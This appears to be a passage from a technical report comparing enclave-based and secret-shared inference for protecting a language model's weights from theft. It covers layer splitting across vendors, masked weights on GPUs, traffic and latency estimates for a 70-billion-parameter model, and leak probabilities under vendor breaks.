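Other researchers have separated public and private weights without using a joint computation. Schlögl and Böhme (2020), in *eNNclave*, cut a model at a chosen layer, run the public part on ordinary hardware and keep the private part in an enclave. LoRA spreads the private weights over many layers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *AegisGuard* that keeping all these weights in an enclave causes long delays because data has to pass in and out so often. Both designs leave the private weights in plaintext inside a single enclave.

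### Why a frontier model gains little

A closed frontier model trained from scratch has no public base, so every layer is secret and freezing layers leaves none that can run outside the joint computation. LoRA doesn't help either, because the base weights W are as secret as the adapter matrices A and B, so the parties also have to compute XW on shares.

Head merging would still work, because it doesn't depend on public weights. The developer would have to retrain the model with fewer heads and accept some loss of quality. On its own, head merging mainly speeds up long prompts, by at most 2.4-fold in the tests with three parties or a dealer.

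The developer could create a public base by publishing the early layers of its own model, but a thief would then have those layers without attacking anything. Marill better suits a company whose valuable secret is modest fine-tuning of a good public model. A thief already has most of such a model, so the company also has less to protect.

### Different layers in different enclaves

An owner whose model isn't built on a public base can still avoid putting the whole model in one enclave. For example, an Intel enclave could run the first third of the layers, an AMD enclave the next third, and another vendor's enclave the rest. Each enclave decrypts only its own layers, computes in plaintext, and passes the intermediate values to the next over an encrypted connection.

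Very little data crosses each boundary. A model with a hidden size of 8,192 passes 8,192 numbers per token from one layer to the next. At two bytes each, this comes to

8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes

or about 16 kilobytes per token. A 10-gigabit connection carries this in 13 microseconds, plus the network delay. A prompt of 1,000 tokens sends about 16 megabytes across the boundary, which takes 13 milliseconds. PUMA needed more than 10,000 times as much traffic per prompt token for a smaller model.

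The number of messages is also small. With three enclaves, each token requires two messages to pass results from one enclave to the next, and a third to send the chosen token back to the first. If each message takes half a millisecond, the network adds 1.5 milliseconds per token, however many layers each enclave runs.

*Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) divided each of several image-recognition models between two Intel SGX enclaves on separate desktop computers, connected at 30 megabits per second. Each enclave received only the weights for its own layers. Two enclaves processed a stream of video frames 1.8 to 2.3 times as fast as one, because the first could start on the next frame while the second finished the previous one.

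A language model generates each user's tokens one at a time, so the enclaves can work in parallel only if they serve several users at once. While the first enclave waits for the last to finish a token, it can work on another user's request.

Li, Li and Gao (2023), in *Secure MLaaS with Temper*, also divide models among SGX enclaves on separate machines. A leader enclave attests the others and collects the users' requests. The system took at most 2.1 times as long as execution without enclaves. Like Serdab, it mainly protects the users' data. Its designers assume that the model's provider owns the servers, so the provider doesn't need to hide the weights from their operator.

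A search found no thorough implementation that divides a language model among different vendors' enclaves to protect its weights. The closest is *TeeTee*, an ETHGlobal hackathon project whose developers split a moderate-sized language model between two enclaves in three days. They wanted to overcome memory limits and share hosting costs, and they published no measurements.

### What one vendor break reveals

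Traffic is low because each enclave computes on plaintext weights, so an attacker who breaks one vendor's enclave gets the weights of every layer that enclave runs.

The comparison with secret sharing depends on how many vendors fail.

| Vendors broken | A third of the layers in each enclave | PUMA's shares in three enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| One | A third of the weights | Nothing |
| Two | Two thirds of the weights | All the weights |
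| Three | All the weights | All the weights |

Splitting by layer exposes less of the model when two vendors' enclaves are broken, but an owner who mainly fears a break of one vendor would prefer secret sharing. Part of a model can also be worth more than its fraction of the weights suggests. In Rathee and colleagues' experiment, a model that had lost the last half of its layers still solved 49.4% of the programming problems after retraining, compared with 61% for the complete model. A thief who stole the first half of a model could try the same retraining, but would probably do worse, because the experiment used a small model and had the complete one as a teacher.

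The attacker could also collect training data from the broken enclave. If that enclave runs the first layers, the attacker can record the values it sends onward and the tokens that come back, and train substitutes for the missing layers on these pairs.

As with PUMA, using NVIDIA GPUs in all three enclaves would undo the separation, because one flaw could expose every layer.

### Masked weights on an ordinary GPU

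An enclave can also keep the weights secret from the GPU. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, a 2026 paper, describes the general method. The enclave masks each weight matrix and gives the masked matrix to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the input by the masked matrix, and the enclave converts the result into the correct product. Lightweight steps such as normalization run inside the enclave.

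Suppose the input is (5, 6) and the weight matrix has the columns (1, 3) and (2, 4). The correct product is

(5 × 1 + 6 × 3, 5 × 2 + 6 × 4) = (23, 34)

The enclave multiplies the first column by 3 and the second by 2, then swaps them. The GPU receives the columns (4, 8) and (3, 9) and computes

(5 × 4 + 6 × 8, 5 × 3 + 6 × 9) = (68, 69)

The enclave swaps these numbers back and divides them by 3 and 2, which gives 69 / 3 = 23 and 68 / 2 = 34. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the GPU would do 16.8 million multiplications per token and the enclave only 4,096 divisions. Real schemes use more elaborate masks but split the work between the GPU and the enclave in a similar way.

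Some schemes also add random numbers to the input before sending it to the GPU. The enclave then has to subtract their effect from the result, and calculating that effect for new random numbers takes as much work as the original multiplication. To save this work, some schemes prepare a few sets of random numbers in advance and reuse them. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that recovered the protected weights from schemes of this kind.

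Newer designs aim for stronger masks, fewer exchanges with the enclave, or both. *LoRO*, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, identifies a statistical weakness in earlier schemes and responds with dense masks that cover all the weights. It builds these masks from small matrices, much as LoRA builds its weight updates.

*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of exchanges between the GPU and the enclave by letting the GPU pass masked values through several masked layers in a row. It hides the weights by repeatedly mixing them in small groups and shuffling the results. The paper reports that SLIM is up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier masking schemes, but this figure doesn't measure how much slower it is than an unprotected model.

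Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured that overhead for their own system, *Amulet*. Amulet exchanges data with the enclave only twice per inference request, once to mask the input and once to unmask the result. On models up to the size of GPT-2, inference with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as inference without protection. Running everything inside the enclave took eight to nine times as long as Amulet.

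The designers of SLIM and Amulet claim strong security, but their claims need independent testing. ArrowCloak was meant to resist earlier attacks, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) has already challenged it.

Masking is most useful on phones, laptops and other devices whose GPUs have no confidential mode. In a data centre, a well-configured confidential GPU slows inference far less than masking does. Masking's one advantage there is that the GPU never holds the plaintext weights, so if the masks are sound, a flaw in NVIDIA's memory protection would not expose the model.

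The owner still depends on the enclave's vendor, because the enclave holds all the masks. The masked weights are in ordinary memory, where the machine's operator can copy them. An operator who also extracts the masks from the enclave can recover the complete model.

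## One 70-billion-parameter model under both designs

The systems described so far ran different models on different hardware, which makes their overheads hard to compare. The example below applies both designs to one model. Its results are calculated from the model's dimensions and a few stated assumptions, not measured. Most of the figures for secret-shared inference are lower bounds.

### The shape of the model

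The example uses the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, the model compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to get scores, and uses the scores to mix those tokens' values. Each layer has 64 query heads but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads. *LIMINAL* gives a head size of 128, so a layer produces 8 × 128 = 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per token. In the feed-forward part, two matrices (gate and up) each turn a token's 8,192 numbers into 28,672. The model applies SiLU to the gate result, multiplies it by the up result, and uses a third matrix (down) to return to 8,192.

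| Matrix | Inputs × outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67.1 million |
| Key | 8,192 × 1,024 | 8.4 million |
| Value | 8,192 × 1,024 | 8.4 million |
| Attention output | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67.1 million |
| Gate | 8,192 × 28,672 | 234.9 million |
| Up | 8,192 × 28,672 | 234.9 million |
| Down | 28,672 × 8,192 | 234.9 million |
| One layer | | 855.6 million |

The 80 layers contain 68.45 billion weights. The vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). One matrix turns tokens into vectors, and another turns vectors back into tokens. Each has 128,000 × 8,192 weights, so together they add 2.1 billion, for a total of about 70.5 billion.

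### Memory and loading

Each weight takes 2 bytes in a serving enclave and 16 bytes at each of PUMA's parties. PUMA ran on CPUs, but suppose someone has adapted it to B200 GPUs, each of which reads its own memory at 8 terabytes per second.

| | Serving enclave | Each of three computing parties |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | 141 GB | 1.13 TB |
| B200s with enough memory | 1 | 7 |
| B200s used in this example | 1 | 8 |
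| Loading time at 10 GB/s per GPU | 14 s | 14 s |
| Reading all the weights once | 18 ms | 18 ms |
| Stored keys and values per token of text | 0.33 MB | 2.6 MB |

The party uses eight GPUs because, according to the confidential-computing company Super Protocol (2026), Blackwell enclaves can have 1, 2, 4 or 8. The loading and reading times match because the party has eight times as much data and eight times as many GPUs. Secret-shared inference takes 24 GPUs in total to hold a model that fits on one.

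The loading speed is the higher of the two that Asad and Grunseid report. At the lower speed, loading would take 40 seconds. Either loading time is acceptable at startup. During decode, reading the weights from GPU memory takes 18 milliseconds per token, which allows up to 57 tokens per second for a single user. Confidential mode would lower that rate by a few per cent at most on a well-configured server. If the weights had to cross the encrypted PCIe link for every token, each token would take 14 seconds.

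The owner also has to deliver the weights. Over a 10-gigabit connection, the encrypted file takes about two minutes. The shares are larger, but two of the three terms of each weight are random, so the owner can send short seeds from which the parties generate them. Only the third term has to be sent in full. Across all the weights, these third terms total 564 gigabytes, which takes seven and a half minutes to send to each of the two parties that hold them. The remaining party needs only seeds. Each of the three parties still needs room for 1.13 terabytes once it starts to compute.

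### What the parties send for each token

In PUMA's multiplication protocol, each party sends one masked 8-byte number per output, in one round. A layer contains seven multiplications that must run in order because each uses the previous result.

| Step | Numbers that each party sends, per token and layer |
|---|---|
| 1. Query, key and value matrices | 10,240 |
| 2. Query times keys | 64 for every token of text so far |
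| 3. Scores times values | 8,192 |
| 4. Attention output matrix | 8,192 |
| 5. Gate and up matrices | 57,344 |
| 6. Gate result times up result | 28,672 |
| 7. Down matrix | 8,192 |

Steps 1, 4, 5 and 7 multiply by weights. Together they have 83,968 outputs, so each party sends at least

83,968 × 80 × 8 bytes = 53.7 million bytes

or about 54 megabytes per token. A 10-gigabit connection carries this in 43 milliseconds. The other three steps multiply intermediate values by each other. With 1,000 tokens of text so far, they raise the total to 118 megabytes.

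The non-linear functions and truncation add much more traffic. LLaMA-7B has about 1.36 million weight-matrix outputs per token, for which the three parties would send 33 megabytes in total. Dong and colleagues measured about 220 megabytes per prompt token, roughly seven times as much. The 70-billion-parameter model has 4.9 times as many of these outputs as LLaMA-7B. If the rest of the traffic grows in proportion, the parties would exchange about 1.1 gigabytes per token.

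Huang and colleagues found that data transfer charges account for most of the price of joint computation. At their rate of $0.02 per gigabyte, the minimum traffic among three parties costs about $3,200 per million tokens. At 1.1 gigabytes per token, the cost would be about $22,000. An owner could avoid these charges by putting all three machines in one building.

### Why the rounds take longer than the data

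Seven multiplications in each of 80 layers take at least 560 rounds. With a one-way delay of 0.5 milliseconds, or about 100 kilometres of optical fibre, 560 rounds take 0.28 seconds per token. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, or about 4,000 kilometres, they take 11 seconds.

Real protocols need many more rounds. Before softmax, for example, the parties must find the largest score. If they compare 1,000 scores in pairs, then compare the winners the same way until one is left, they need ten stages. Each stage takes at least six rounds to compare the numbers and one to select the larger, which adds at least 70 rounds per layer and 5,600 for the whole model. Some systems avoid this search by subtracting a constant instead of the largest score. Huang and colleagues estimate that finding the maximum accounts for less than 20% of the overhead for single requests, so most of the overhead would remain.

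Their measurements of network sensitivity allow a rough estimate of the total. At the same bandwidth, a CrypTen request to the 12-layer BERT-base took 5.2 seconds with a 0.02-millisecond round trip and 182 seconds with a 70-millisecond round trip. The difference implies about 2,500 rounds, or 210 per layer. The equivalent figure for Sigma is 38 to 94 per layer, depending on which results one uses. The table applies these rates to 80 layers and counts a single one-way delay per round.

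| Basis | Rounds per token | Delay at 0.5 ms | Delay at 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven multiplications per layer | 560 | 0.28 s | 11 s |
| Sigma | 3,000 to 7,500 | 1.5 to 3.8 s | 1 to 2.5 min |
| CrypTen | 17,000 | 8.4 s | 5.6 min |

PUMA works more like CrypTen, since both compute non-linear functions on ordinary shares. Sigma's lower figure depends on a dealer that supplies new keys for every token.

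For a 500-token answer, the serving enclave needs about 9 seconds for the 499 decode passes. The three parties would wait at least 2.3 minutes for the network at the shorter distance and 93 minutes at the longer one. At CrypTen's rate, the wait at the shorter distance would be 70 minutes. These waits exclude the parties' own computation, which probably took up most of PUMA's 164 seconds per token on a model a tenth of the size.

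### A prompt of 1,000 tokens

Prefill runs all the prompt's tokens through the layers together, so the 560 rounds still take 0.28 or 11 seconds, but the traffic grows with the length of the prompt.

| | One token in decode | Prompt of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Data each party sends for products with weights | 54 MB | 54 GB |
| Time to send it at 10 Gbit/s | 0.043 s | 43 s |
| 560 rounds at 0.5 ms | 0.28 s | 0.28 s |
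| 560 rounds at 20 ms | 11 s | 11 s |

Prefill time therefore depends more on bandwidth than on distance, while decode time depends more on distance. Even at 20 milliseconds of latency, sending the data for the prompt takes about four times as long as waiting for the communication rounds.

The traffic for attention scores grows with the square of the prompt length. Comparing each of 1,000 tokens with every other one, in 64 heads and 80 layers, gives 5.1 billion scores, or 41 gigabytes from each party. The parties can save up to half of this by skipping comparisons with later tokens, which the model ignores. Without this saving, all seven multiplications require 118 gigabytes of traffic and take 95 seconds. If the prompt doubles to 2,000 tokens, the traffic for the weight matrices doubles to 107 gigabytes, but the traffic for the scores quadruples to 164 gigabytes.

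Huang and colleagues found that attention traffic mattered little on BERT-base for texts of up to 512 tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model fits this finding, because a new token's attention scores need more traffic than the weight matrices only when the text is longer than 83,968 / 64 = 1,312 tokens.

PUMA's measured overhead for non-linear functions would bring the total data exchanged for the prompt to more than a terabyte. The serving enclave exchanges no data with other enclaves and performs about 141 trillion arithmetic operations, which take 0.14 seconds if the GPU sustains a quadrillion per second.

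### Why batching doesn't remove the delay

The parties can process one token for each of many users in the same rounds. Each message then contains numbers for all the users, but the minimum delay per round stays the same. The next table adds the minimum delay for 560 rounds to the time it takes to send 54 megabytes per user at 10 gigabits per second.

| Users in the batch | Wait per token at 0.5 ms | Total tokens per second | Wait per token at 20 ms | Total tokens per second |
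|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 s | 3.1 | 11.2 s | 0.09 |
| 32 | 1.7 s | 19 | 12.6 s | 2.5 |
| 128 | 5.8 s | 22 | 16.7 s | 7.7 |

At 20 milliseconds per round, a batch of 128 users produces 86 times as many tokens per second as a single user, but each user waits about 50% longer for every token. Batching can't reduce the 11 seconds of network delay per token, because each user's next token depends on the previous one and must go through all 560 rounds. Bandwidth also limits total output to 23 tokens per second on a 10-gigabit connection, regardless of batch size, because each token requires 54 megabytes of traffic.

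Huang and colleagues observed the same pattern on BERT-base with CrypTen. On a fast network with a 70-millisecond round trip, batches of 128 raised throughput 51-fold. A single request took 182 seconds, though, and their throughput figure implies that a batch of 128 took about 440 seconds. Batching also saves energy. For the smaller models, processors waiting for messages used up to nearly half the energy.

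### The probability of a leak

These delays are worthwhile only if secret-shared inference makes the weights harder to steal. Suppose three vendors, A, B and C, each have an independent 5% chance of a vendor break while the model is in use, and the attacker already has the encrypted weight file. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody has reliable data on how often such breaks will happen.

Under threshold release, the serving enclave runs on vendor A's hardware, and three key holders, one on each vendor's hardware, guard the weight key with a threshold of two. The weights leak if vendor A breaks. If vendor A holds, they still leak if both B and C break, because the attacker can then rebuild the key:

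0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0524

The probability is about 5.2%. Under secret-shared inference, each party runs on a different vendor's hardware, and the weights leak if at least two vendors break. There are three ways for exactly two to break, and one way for all three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.0073

This is about 0.7%, or one seventh of the probability under threshold release. The calculation assumes either that an attacker can read a broken enclave but not change what it does, or that the protocol withstands malicious parties.

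The key store accounts for only 0.24 percentage points of the 5.2%, so a higher threshold could barely lower it. A single key server on vendor A's hardware would lower the probability slightly, to 5.0%, because the attacker would gain nothing from breaking B and C. A single key server on vendor B's hardware would raise it to 9.75%, since a break at either A or B would be enough. The main reason to split the key is to guard against dishonest administrators and stolen accounts, which this calculation leaves out.

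Secret sharing's advantage shrinks as vendors become less reliable. If each vendor has a 1% chance of being compromised, the weights leak with a probability of 1.01% under threshold release and 0.03% under secret-shared inference, a 34-fold difference. If each has a 20% chance, the probabilities are 23% and 10%, about a twofold difference.

### Shared flaws, mixed hardware and replicas

Real vendors' failures are not fully independent, since TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD processors and a software bug could affect every party. Suppose that, in addition to the separate risks, there is a 1% chance of a flaw that breaks everything. The probability under threshold release rises from 5.2% to

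0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0524 = 0.0619

or 6.2%. Under secret-shared inference it rises from 0.7% to 1.7%. The same 1% more than doubles the risk of the shared computation but adds less than a fifth to the risk of the serving enclave. At 5%, the two designs would reach 10.0% and 5.7%. An owner who pays for secret sharing therefore has good reason to spend effort on making the parties' software and physical locations independent too.

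A serving enclave's processor and GPU often come from different vendors, as in Google Cloud's confidential machines with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. If each vendor has a 5% chance of a break, the chance that neither breaks is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the weights have a 9.75% chance of leaking from the enclave. Including the key store's risk raises this to 10.0%.

An owner who needs more capacity or protection against outages may run replicas, which are further serving enclaves with the same model. If there is one on each of the three vendors' hardware, every vendor break exposes the weights:

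1 − 0.95³ = 0.143

The probability is about 14%, nearly three times that of a single enclave. If all the replicas also use GPUs from a fourth vendor, it rises to 18.5%.

Replicas don't have to increase the risk under secret-shared inference. If the owner copies all three parties and keeps each party's shares on the same vendor's hardware in every replica, an attacker still has to break two vendors. The owner must not move existing shares between vendors. If vendor A's hardware holds the first and second terms of every weight in one replica and the second and third in another, breaking vendor A exposes all three terms. The owner can avoid this by creating fresh shares for each replica.

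### Who sells confidential GPUs

The probability stays at 0.7% only if the three parties use different vendors for their GPUs as well as their processors. NVIDIA currently dominates the market for confidential GPUs. ABI Research's *Confidential Computing Expands from CPUs to GPUs, Containers, and Agentic AI* describes it as the leader, with its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, and mentions Intel, AMD and Arm for processors and the connections to other chips. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing power, lists five GPUs with a confidential mode, all from NVIDIA.

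Intel's TDX Connect creates a secure channel between its processors and PCIe-compliant accelerators from any vendor, according to Intel's *Confidential Computing*. Intel suggests using its processors without an accelerator for work such as running small models.

AMD is the most likely second source. AMD (2026) launched its MI400 series in July and advertises secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and other hardware protections. In a separate brochure, AMD claims device attestation and memory encryption for its Helios racks, which use the MI455X. ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that AMD named confidential computing among the themes of this generation. AMD's announcements give no measurements of these protections. AMD expects large deployments of the racks in the second half of 2026.

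The MI455X would suit a computing party well. Each GPU has 432 gigabytes of memory, and a tray in the rack combines four GPUs with one AMD processor. A tray therefore has 1.73 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for one party's 1.13 terabytes of shares.

### How a common GPU defeats the split

If all three parties use NVIDIA GPUs, one flaw in the GPUs' memory protection can expose the whole model, even when the processors come from three vendors. The weights then leak if NVIDIA breaks or, failing that, if two of the three processor vendors do:

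0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0073 = 0.0569

The probability rises from 0.7% to 5.7%, slightly above the 5.2% for a serving enclave that depends on a single vendor. The table includes the effect of the 1% shared flaw.

| Arrangement | Independent breaks only | With a 1% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Serving enclave from one vendor | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Serving enclave with processor and GPU from different vendors | 10.0% | 10.9% |
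| Serving enclaves on three vendors' hardware | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| The same, with GPUs from a fourth vendor | 18.5% | 19.4% |
| Secret-shared inference on three separate vendors' hardware | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Secret-shared inference with the same GPU vendor for all parties | 5.7% | 6.6% |

If both designs use NVIDIA GPUs, secret-shared inference is still less risky than a serving enclave with a mixed processor and GPU, but the difference shrinks from sevenfold to less than twofold. Replacing the GPUs at only one party doesn't help against a flaw at NVIDIA, because the other two parties' shares are enough to reconstruct the weights.

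Each GPU vendor can therefore supply at most one party. One party could run entirely on NVIDIA hardware, since Super Protocol's list includes Vera Rubin systems with NVIDIA's own processors. A second could use an AMD processor and AMD GPUs, if AMD's new protections prove sound. The third could use an Intel processor without a GPU, but the other two would have to wait for it in every layer. If an Intel server reads its memory at 1 terabyte per second, reading 1.13 terabytes of shares takes 1.1 seconds per token, about 60 times as long as on eight B200s. Alternatively, the owner could run the third party on its own GPUs. These can come from any vendor if the owner's premises keep the attacker away from them, because the party's safety then doesn't depend on an enclave.
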